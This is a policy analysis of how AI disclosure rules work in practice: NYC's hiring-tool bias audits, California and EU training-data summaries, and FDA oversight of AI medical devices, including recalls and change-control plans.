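Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 200 of the men and 114 of the women. The selection rates are 50 percent and 38 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.38 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't mention this rule of thumb, known as the "four-fifths rule." In the example, the ratio would have reached 0.8 if the tool had advanced six more women.

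Auditors repeat the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for each combination of these with sex, because a tool could have acceptable ratios for women and for Black applicants but still reject most Black women. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This comparison can miss bias near the top. A tool could put equal shares of men and women above the median, for a ratio of 1.0, while nearly all of its top tenth were men. An employer that interviewed only the top tenth would see very few women.

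Missing data can also make a tool look better than it is. The calculation leaves out people who don't state their sex or race, and the summary only has to report how many there were. If 50 of the 300 women in the example had not stated their sex, and the tool had advanced ten of those 50, the audit would count 250 women, of whom 104 advanced, and the ratio would be 0.83 instead of 0.76. Ratios for small groups can also be unreliable. One of the city's own sample audits gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33, but it covers only twelve of them, three of whom scored above the median. Auditors are therefore allowed to leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2 percent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

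These are ordinary statistical problems that a competent reviewer could spot. The auditor can test the tool without understanding how it works, just as journalists could test COMPAS without its formula.

### How employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the City of New York's rules, an employer does this if it:

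- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion; or
- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

Suppose two employers rent the same program for scoring résumés. The first gives the score a weight of 40 percent and gives experience and a recruiter's rating 30 percent each. The law applies because the score has the largest weight. The second employer gives the score and the recruiter's rating 50 percent each. The law doesn't apply there because the score doesn't outweigh the rating, even though the score has more weight than it does at the first employer.

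Each employer makes this judgement for itself and doesn't have to tell anyone the result. It may not even have written down the weights, since a recruiter can take a score into account without assigning it a percentage. The law also doesn't cover some uses, such as searching a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply, because those people are not yet candidates.

The law places no duty on the vendor, which probably knows which employers use its tool. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. Leaving vendors out of the law also makes audits harder, because neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data or to how the tool works.

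### The search for published audits

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. Most of the employers came from the university's careers office, which listed firms that had recently hired its graduates. The researchers added the country's top 100 internship providers and some employers they already knew had posted audits. They removed businesses far from New York and drew a random sample of 391 from the rest. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed, which turned up two more audits.

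| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so the figures may not hold for jobs in shops or warehouses. Including employers already known to have posted audits probably raised the count. But the count of notices may be too low, because employers can email them and the students did not apply for any jobs.

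The study found no posted audit for about 95 percent of employers, but it can't show that all of them were breaking the law. An employer may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may never have heard of the law. It may also still be looking for an auditor, have posted its audit somewhere hard to find, or have paid for an audit and withheld the results. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

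The audits that employers published were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. It may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked. This is the pattern one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, though it does not prove that they are.

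More audits appeared later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the reports they could find as of early November 2024. There were 44, which is still few for a city of New York's size.

### What state auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, reviewed DCWP's first two years of enforcement and published the results in December 2025. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department received very few complaints about hiring tools in that time and had not checked whether its system for receiving them worked. The state auditors checked by calling the city's 311 helpline with test complaints. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain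 to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

DCWP had also reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Both work for a consultancy that sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. The 17 are suspected violations, and one company may account for several, so they don't show that half of the companies broke the law. But the gap between one and 17 is too large to explain by a few borderline cases. City staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

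The department had never been well equipped for the job. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. She described the department's approach as "education-first" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

The review could catch companies that had posted a poor audit, but not those that had posted nothing, because DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits. Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made those lists.

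### Why few people complain

The department relied on complaints to find employers that had posted nothing. Its guidance asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool. But applicants usually learn about a tool from the employer's notice, so when an employer breaks the law by giving no notice, they lack the information they need to complain. Even an applicant who suspects that software rejected them can't tell whether the law covers the software, because that depends on how much weight the employer gave the score. The employer may also have given notice in a general statement on its careers page that doesn't mention the specific job. Trained students struggled to find these statements, so ordinary applicants will rarely see them.

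An employer with poor results has good reason not to publish them. A published ratio of 0.76 could help rejected applicants or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission build a case against the employer. The fine for not publishing is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and argue that a discrimination case could cost much more, although the federal settlement they cite was smaller, at $365,000. But very few employers are likely to pay a fine at all. If the chance were one in a hundred, the expected cost of even the maximum fine would be about $5,500 a year.

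In the unravelling argument, people infer from a firm's silence that its results are bad. That inference is weak here because most silent employers may have nothing to report. Suppose that 20 of every 100 employers use a covered tool, and that five of the 20 have poor results. If only the other 15 publish, 85 employers are silent, and about 6 percent of them are withholding poor results. An applicant who avoided all 85 would rule out 80 employers that don't use a covered tool in order to avoid the five with poor results.

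Local Law 144 has failed for reasons that have little to do with how capable the software is. Rost may still be right that disclosure can work for simple systems, but a simple calculation is little help when New York never established which employers had to disclose.

### Possible repairs

DCWP told the state auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. This is a weak defence, since DCWP had hardly looked at the employers most likely to provide such evidence. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate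 the potential violations the auditors had found.

It's not clear that the law ever forced DCWP to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the state auditors concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The law's text doesn't require a complaint before the city can go to court.

The department may now be more willing to act. Sam Levine, a former senior Federal Trade Commission official, became commissioner in early 2026, and the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given the department more money and staff. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale warns companies to expect tougher investigations and advises them to list the hiring tools they use. Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and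 protections* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

More inspectors would make it riskier for employers not to disclose their audits, but inspectors would still have to work out how much weight each employer gives a tool's scores. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the result, and putting all the audits in one public place. Inspectors would then only have to establish that an employer used such a tool. Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio. On its own, a minimum could give employers with poor results another reason to hide them.

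The law has probably changed some employers' behaviour even without much enforcement. One company told the researchers that it uses hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes others that stopped using them. No one knows whether applicants are better off, because the law doesn't require audits of the human recruiters who took over.

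Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect, and has required them to tell employees when they use it. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's, keeping the notices but dropping the bias audit, according to Cunningham and Witt.

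## Training-data summaries in California and the European Union

New York could not tell which employers its law covered. Rules on training data mostly avoid that problem because the makers of the leading AI models are well known. Outsiders don't know which books, websites and conversations went into the models. The European Union has required developers to publish a summary of that material since August 2025, and California has since January 2026. Although some of these systems are among the most capable in the world, keeping their training data secret is ordinary commercial secrecy, which Rost calls proprietary opacity and expects disclosure to fix.

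### What the two laws require

Governor Newsom signed California's law, AB 2013, in September 2024. Under Civil Code section 3111, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, meaning one that produces text, images or other content, must post documentation about its training data on their website. The requirement covers free and paid systems released since the start of 2022 and applies again before each substantial modification. The documentation must address twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was, whether any of it was personal or under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether an AI model generated some of it.

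Legislators mainly had consumers in mind. The bill's official analysis said consumers would use the information to compare competing systems, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes other aims that came later. A judiciary committee hoped the bill would reduce bias and false answers and ease privacy and copyright concerns. The California Labor Federation wanted workers to know what lay behind the systems that might be used to judge them. Meanwhile, industry objections led to less detailed disclosure requirements. A "description" of the datasets became a "high-level summary", and developers could give the number of data points as a general range.

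The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of their training data using a standard form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) puts copyright first among its aims, because authors and publishers need information to enforce their rights. The Commission also expects the summaries to help people protect their personal data, and to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its training data was. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

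How much a developer must reveal depends on where it got the data.

| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link, for any dataset above 3% of the public data used for that type of content |
| Works licensed from rights holders | Whether such licences exist, and for which types of content |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
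| Websites the developer scraped | Names of its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), dates, a description, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| The developer's own users | Whether it used their data, and from which products |
| Output of other AI models | Names of models on the market, otherwise a general description |

The developer does not have to reveal the mix of sources and gives only a rough total for each type of content. For text, the middle option runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so one developer could use 10,000 times as much text as another and tick the same box. Open Future, whose proposals influenced the form's structure, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission chose broad ranges instead of the precise figures the group had requested.

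### Looking for one book

Shen and colleagues describe three ways in which data-disclosure laws fall short. A law has a specification gap when the information it requires is not enough to achieve the law's purpose, and an enforcement gap when nobody makes sure that developers publish that information accurately. It has an impact gap when the information, even if accurate, changes neither developers' practices nor the public's understanding.

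To find the specification gap, Shen and colleagues match each purpose to the least access that would serve it. They distinguish five levels:

- **1a, dataset information:** a description of what the data contains and how the developer processed it.
- **1b, supply-chain information:** an account of how the developer got the data, from whom and on what terms.
- **2a, membership access:** a yes or no answer about whether a particular item is in the data.
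- **2b, subset access:** a sample or some other part of the data.
- **2c, full access:** all of it.

California's law and the EU's form both require only descriptions of training data. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained a model on a particular novel. In California, the novelist might read a notice like Google's, which covers all its generative AI services and in which Google states that datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". That could be true of almost any novel still in copyright, so the novelist can't use it to find out whether the developer used that particular book.

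In the European Union, how much a novelist can learn about whether a developer trained on their book depends on how the developer got it. If the developer scraped 50,000 websites, including the publisher's, it must list the 5,000 that supplied the most content. If the publisher's site ranked 20,000th, it won't appear. If it ranked 500th, the novelist learns that the developer took something from the site, which may not have been the novel. A developer that got the book from a little-known private collection can describe the collection in general terms, and one that scanned a printed copy need only describe its offline sources. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped an unlisted site, and the answer need not cover individual books.

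Membership access would answer the novelist's question directly and tell other people whether a model's training data included their personal details, but Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires it. It is also hard to define what counts as being "in the data", because a search for exact strings of words can miss a translation, a paraphrase or a copy full of scanning errors. And a novelist who doubts the developer's denial needs somebody with access to the data to check it.

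A sample of the training data would be nearly useless to a novelist checking whether a developer used their novel. If the developer trained on ten million books, including the novel, and released a random 100,000, the novel would have a 1 percent chance of appearing. A novelist who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the developer had used it would still put the chance at 49.7 percent after failing to find it. The same sample would be good for judging data quality, since 100,000 books are enough to estimate what share of the full collection is in Polish. However, Shen and colleagues point out that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can give some examples more weight during training.

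Full access to training data is the surest way to find a particular book in it, and so far litigation has provided more access than disclosure laws have. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a US district court allowed data owners to inspect training data for unauthorised use of their work. Finding the book would still not prove that the developer broke the law. When Shen and colleagues wrote, it was unsettled whether training is fair use under US copyright law, and if it is, disclosure will not protect authors.

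### Why the finished model is poor evidence

The novelist could instead prompt the model with the novel's first lines and see whether it continues them. If it doesn't, that proves little, because a model can train on a text, and even memorise it, without reproducing it on request. Even researchers who try to extract training data recover only part of it. A successful continuation is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because the passage may have reached the model through reviews or quotations. Shen and colleagues also cite experiments in which models completed passages word for word although the training data contained none of the passages' original word sequences.

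Checking a developer's list of training data means testing both its precision, the share of listed datasets that the developer actually used, and its recall, the share of used datasets that appear on the list. If a developer trained on 1,000 datasets and lists only 800 of them, the list has 100 percent precision and 80 percent recall. An outsider with copies of the listed data can test precision by comparing how well the model predicts that text with how well it predicts similar text it has not seen. If the model consistently predicts the listed text better, it probably trained on it. To test recall, the outsider has to guess which datasets are missing from the list before testing for them. Copyright holders care mostly about recall, because a developer has little reason to disclose the sources most likely to get it sued.

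Some technical remedies are in development. Authors can plant a unique string of text, called a canary, in work they publish and later test whether a model recognises it. Canaries help only with future work, and only if the developer doesn't remove them. A developer could also commit cryptographically to a fixed dataset before training, then prove that every training step used only that data. Such proofs depend on exact matches, so a slightly altered copy of a book would count as a different text.

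Like Guha and colleagues, Shen and colleagues take a warning from American food labels, which inspired many proposals for "nutrition facts" for AI. Regulators policed food labels poorly, even though a laboratory can buy a carton of juice and measure its vitamin C. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Lawsuits by competitors partly make up for this weak enforcement. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its pomegranate claims, while a federal agency was investigating POM's own claims about preventing disease. AI regulators have far fewer experts than food regulators do, and no comparable laboratory test for most of what a data summary contains.

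Food labels also show how a company can comply by disclosing too much. When US law began to require allergen labels for sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because manufacturers risk little by over-reporting. Similarly, a developer risks little by writing that its data "may include" copyrighted works. The statement is true whatever data the developer used, so nobody can show that the developer left something out.

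### What developers have published

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted documents under AB 2013. OpenAI's is short and lists broad categories, such as publicly available data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google's is about as brief but acknowledges that some datasets include personal information. Anthropic's is the most detailed and attempts to address every topic in the law. Shen and colleagues judged that none was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

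California gives developers little reason to disclose more. AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it or provide for audits. The attorney general can probably sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Even if a court counted every day as a separate violation, a year without disclosure would cost at most $912,500. Listing the pirated books it trained on could cost a large developer much more in a copyright case. Private plaintiffs can sue too, but they would have to show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose something. Losing money because the developer used their work would not be enough. They could win only a court order or the return of what they lost.

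The EU's fines are larger, at up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Commission could not impose them during the rule's first year, and most developers ignored the form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search found four from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not presented as a summary under the Act.

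The researchers scored these five documents on up to 242 points. Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public initiative, scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33 and 25 percent. Microsoft had answered a question about its use of public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The scores measure how well developers filled in the form, including its optional fields. The researchers didn't compare the answers with the training data, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a summary is true. But the Apertus summary does show that a developer without a technology giant's resources can complete the form.

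By 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, the count of public summaries had risen to 39. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, covers summaries from at least five of the six large developers that had published none in January. The legal duty had not changed in the meantime, so the approach of fines probably explains much of the increase.

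The summaries averaged about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer listed the websites it had scraped, although the form explicitly requires this. Most reported using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which of its dated versions they used, so publishers can't check whether their pages were included. Mistral did not name its crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them. OpenAI had published a summary for one version of GPT-5.6, called Luna, but not for another, called Sol. That may be lawful if Sol is a modified version of Luna. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

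Even complete and truthful summaries might change little. Most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get, so a customer who objects to the use of copyrighted books may have no good model to switch to. Few customers would read a list of thousands of websites. Shen and colleagues would therefore design disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits that can interpret them for everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab already does this work, but it had to hunt for many of the summaries because developers had put them on obscure pages.

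### Trade secrets and compelled speech

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general in December 2025 to block AB 2013. It argues that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint. On this view, a state that forces a company to publish them destroys its property, contrary to the Fifth Amendment, and compels it to speak, contrary to the First.

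The commercial argument has some merit. Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1 model, yet Shen and colleagues note that outsiders know little about the data that made it so good at mathematics and coding. A rival that learned what data was used could avoid much of the expense of working it out. xAI also complains that the law doesn't make clear what consumers would gain, which leaves competitors as the real beneficiaries. Shen and colleagues favour transparency, but they recognise in that complaint the specification gap they describe.

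The advocacy group CAIDP, which supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This doesn't fully answer xAI, since a clever selection of other people's material can be valuable. But a high-level summary need not reveal the selection, and xAI has published a summary for Grok in Europe. On compelled speech, California has the support of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, which argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

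On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the California law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). *When Courts Become the Regulator* (Mondaq, 2026) emphasises that he did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). In July, CAIDP expected a ruling later in the year.

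AB 2013's vagueness probably helps California in court, because three paragraphs of general description are unlikely to reveal a trade secret. A version detailed enough to help the novelist would give xAI a stronger case. Membership access, which lets people ask whether a particular work is in the training data, might avoid this problem, since a yes or no about one book reveals very little to a rival. Thousands of answers would reveal more, so a developer would have to limit who can ask and how often.

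### The Commission's requests

In late August 2026, the Commission used its new powers for the first time. It sent leading developers questions about safety and security, and asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the companies in the second group had not published the form or had not answered informal questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), but the Commission has not named them.

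Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) explains that the requests legally require companies to supply the missing summaries, and that a misleading or incomplete reply can itself lead to a fine. A company that doesn't reply can expect a second request, and then a fine if it ignores that too. The prospect of a fine is a much more credible threat than anything in AB 2013 and may well produce the missing summaries, but they won't tell the novelist whether a developer used the book. The Commission can check that a developer has filled in the form correctly, but the Act doesn't have it check work by work what went into a model.

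The Commission has since asked for views on stronger measures. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) lists several under discussion, including independent audits, compulsory disclosure of web crawlers, and a "rebuttable presumption" of use tied to developers' transparency duties. Under the last, a court would assume that the developer had used a work unless the developer proved otherwise. The novelist would no longer have to find a gap in somebody else's list, and developers with poor records would have the most to lose. The Commission says it has not yet chosen among the options.

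## Medical AI: disclosure backed by approval and recall

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device usually has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The FDA can refuse a device if the evidence for it is poor, and can have it fixed or withdrawn if it later proves unsafe. Neither New York's hiring law nor California's training-data law gives a regulator such power over a product. Rost graded the FDA's regime higher than any other AI regime in the sample, so it is a good example of what disclosure gains when it is tied to approval.

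### Three routes to market

The evidence a maker must submit depends mainly on how risky the device is. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three routes:

- 510(k) notification, mostly for moderate-risk devices. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, by comparing their intended use, technology and test performance.
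- De Novo classification, for novel devices of low or moderate risk.
- Premarket approval, for high-risk devices. The maker must supply clinical evidence.

The FDA's list of authorised AI devices grew from 1,451 to 1,614 in the year to September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Most help to read medical images. Nearly all were authorised through the 510(k) route, which accounted for 1,195 of the 1,247 devices listed in July 2025, according to Lenz's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (2025). A maker using this route can rely on an older device's record, which is reasonable if the two devices are alike and the older one worked well.

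Some medical software needs no authorisation. Congress excluded certain programs that advise doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. Abulibdeh, Celi and Sejdić (2025), in *The illusion of safety*, doubt that many clinicians have the time or expertise to do so. As with New York's hiring law, a company must first work out whether the rules apply.

### Approving changes in advance

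Device review assumes that a product will stay much the same after sale, which suits a hip implant better than software its maker wants to keep improving. A maker generally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA authorises specific changes in advance. The agency explains what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025.

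1. The maker lists each change it intends to make and the performance it expects. It also states how often it will update the device, whether the updates will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. It writes a protocol for collecting new data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update. The protocol sets the pass mark in advance and keeps test data separate from training data.
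3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how its tests will control the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the listed changes without asking again, as long as it follows the protocol and keeps records.

A plan can't change what the device is for. The FDA also thinks most changes to the conditions or patients a device covers are too hard to judge beforehand. If the maker departs from the plan, the device is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can go to court to seize it or stop its sale.

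One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves suspect images up the radiologist's queue. Suppose the original version catches 85 percent of misplaced tubes. The plan sets a target of at least 90 percent after retraining, and the whole 95 percent confidence interval must lie above that target. The maker tests the retrained model on 400 new X-rays that show misplaced tubes, and it catches 376 of them. That is 94 percent, with an interval of about 91 to 96 percent, so the maker can release the update. If the model had caught 94 out of only 100, the interval would have extended down to about 88 percent and the update would have failed. A model could reach the target by flagging almost every X-ray, so a sensible plan would limit false alarms too.

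Now suppose the maker uses the same X-rays to teach the program to spot collapsed lungs, and it does this just as accurately. The maker has to go back to the FDA, because the plan covered only feeding tubes.

An update to Fibresolve shows how much depends on the pass mark. Fibresolve analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its maker, Imvaria, added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for Imvaria, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, 2026). The old version detected 34 of the 83 cases, while the new one detected 37 and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

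The new version passed because the company could rule out that it was more than ten percentage points worse than the version the FDA originally authorised. That margin is generous for a tool that catches 41 percent of cases, since a ten-point drop would mean missing about a quarter of the cases it catches. Comparing against the original version is a useful safeguard, because if a maker compared each update only with the last one, several small losses could add up to a large one.

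Few devices have such plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports them for 16.7 percent of the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

### What the public can see

The FDA reads the maker's full submission, while hospitals and patients usually get a public summary. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examines these summaries for 691 devices. Makers did not report safety assessment results for 72 percent of the devices or any assessment of bias for 91 percent. They disclosed potential health risks for only 6 percent. Safety results were missing more often for devices that took the 510(k) route than for devices that took the other two routes, although only 23 devices took those.

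Fewer than half of the summaries for devices authorised in 2024 gave the sex or race of the patients in the data. A hospital whose patients differ from the national average would want this information before buying a device. Longer summaries may not help. Lui and Wang (2026) suggest in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give readers little basis for judging fairness.

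These gaps don't prove that the FDA lacked the evidence. But devices with less public evidence have had more recalls, according to Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, of which 43 had a recall. (A recall can mean a repair or a software fix as well as a withdrawal.)

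| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Much of the difference may come from other features of the devices. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1 percent, against 2.1 percent for software alone, and some of their faults were mechanical or electrical. After adjusting for such features, Ren and colleagues estimated that missing information raised the risk of recall at any given time by 39 percent. But the plausible range ran from 16 percent lower to three and a half times as high, so a hospital should probably treat missing information as a mild warning.

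### Problems that nobody reports

Once a device is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on reports of malfunctions and injuries, which it collects in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report certain events, but reporting is voluntary for doctors. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* counts 489 reports for 36 of the 691 devices it covers: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

The other 655 devices may have worked well, or nobody may have noticed or reported their faults. The recalls suggest that a lack of reports is weak evidence that a device works well. In Ren and colleagues' data, only 14 of the 43 recalled devices had a MAUDE report. Another seven appeared in safety notices on European regulators' websites, and 22 appeared in neither source. The researchers matched reports to devices by name, so they may have missed some. Some recalls may also have no report because the maker found and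 fixed the fault before it affected anyone.

MAUDE works best for events that somebody recognises as a device's fault, such as a crash or an overheating machine. A gradual loss of accuracy is much harder to see. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanners, and a tool that used to miss 10 percent of fractures starts to miss 15 percent, or 50 more in every 1,000. Each extra miss looks like the occasional mistake that everyone expects, so radiologists have little reason to report it. To find the problem, somebody has to compare the tool's readings with the final diagnoses of many patients. The FDA asks makers how they will track misdiagnoses that don't count as adverse events, but it asks this in its advice on change plans, which most devices don't have.

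Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the regime is weakest after a device is approved. Makers are responsible for monitoring their own devices, methods vary across the industry, and outsiders can see little of what makers do or whether it works. Abulibdeh and colleagues want monitoring to be compulsory and to follow common standards, with a review of the authorisation if performance drops. They also propose that independent auditors test devices before and after approval and publish their findings.

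Part of their case concerns algorithms that keep learning after sale. That concern seems less pressing, because a maker needs either a change plan or a new submission for significant changes. But their case for monitoring doesn't depend on the device learning, because the fracture tool in the example got worse without changing.

They also criticize the evidence gathered before sale, and later work supports them. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Accuracy may be enough for some tools, since finding a misplaced feeding tube sooner is plainly useful. For others, a more accurate reading may not change the treatment, and only a study of patients would show whether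 the tool helps.

The FDA accepts that oversight should continue throughout a device's life. In September 2025, it asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. The Congressional Research Service describes a continuing dispute over whether the agency needs new powers to do more. Congress's audit office recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify the legal changes it needs, and Congress has since asked for a report on the agency's powers to monitor devices in use. Others think existing law is flexible enough.

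The FDA would also need staff to use any new powers. Rost noted that the agency's workforce had shrunk, while its list of AI devices grew by 163 in the latest year. A reviewer assesses each device once, before sale, but someone has to monitor it for as long as hospitals use it. The monitoring work therefore grows even when the number of applications doesn't.

### Generative AI devices

By September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. It had given several such devices "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review but doesn't permit sale. One is an application from RecovryAI that deals directly with patients. Two others draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

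Medical devices that use generative AI are hard to review by the usual method because people can ask them almost anything, and similar questions can get different answers. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that considers assessing them more like doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages of assessment. The maker would test the device's clinical knowledge, safety and communication outside the clinic, then confirm that it works under realistic clinical conditions. Scrutiny would increase with the device's autonomy and the harm a wrong answer could do.

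Many of these devices run on another company's general-purpose model. The device maker may know little about how that company trained the model, so it can't pass the information on to the FDA. The device's behaviour could also change when the other company updates its model, which would make it hard for the device maker to keep to a change plan.

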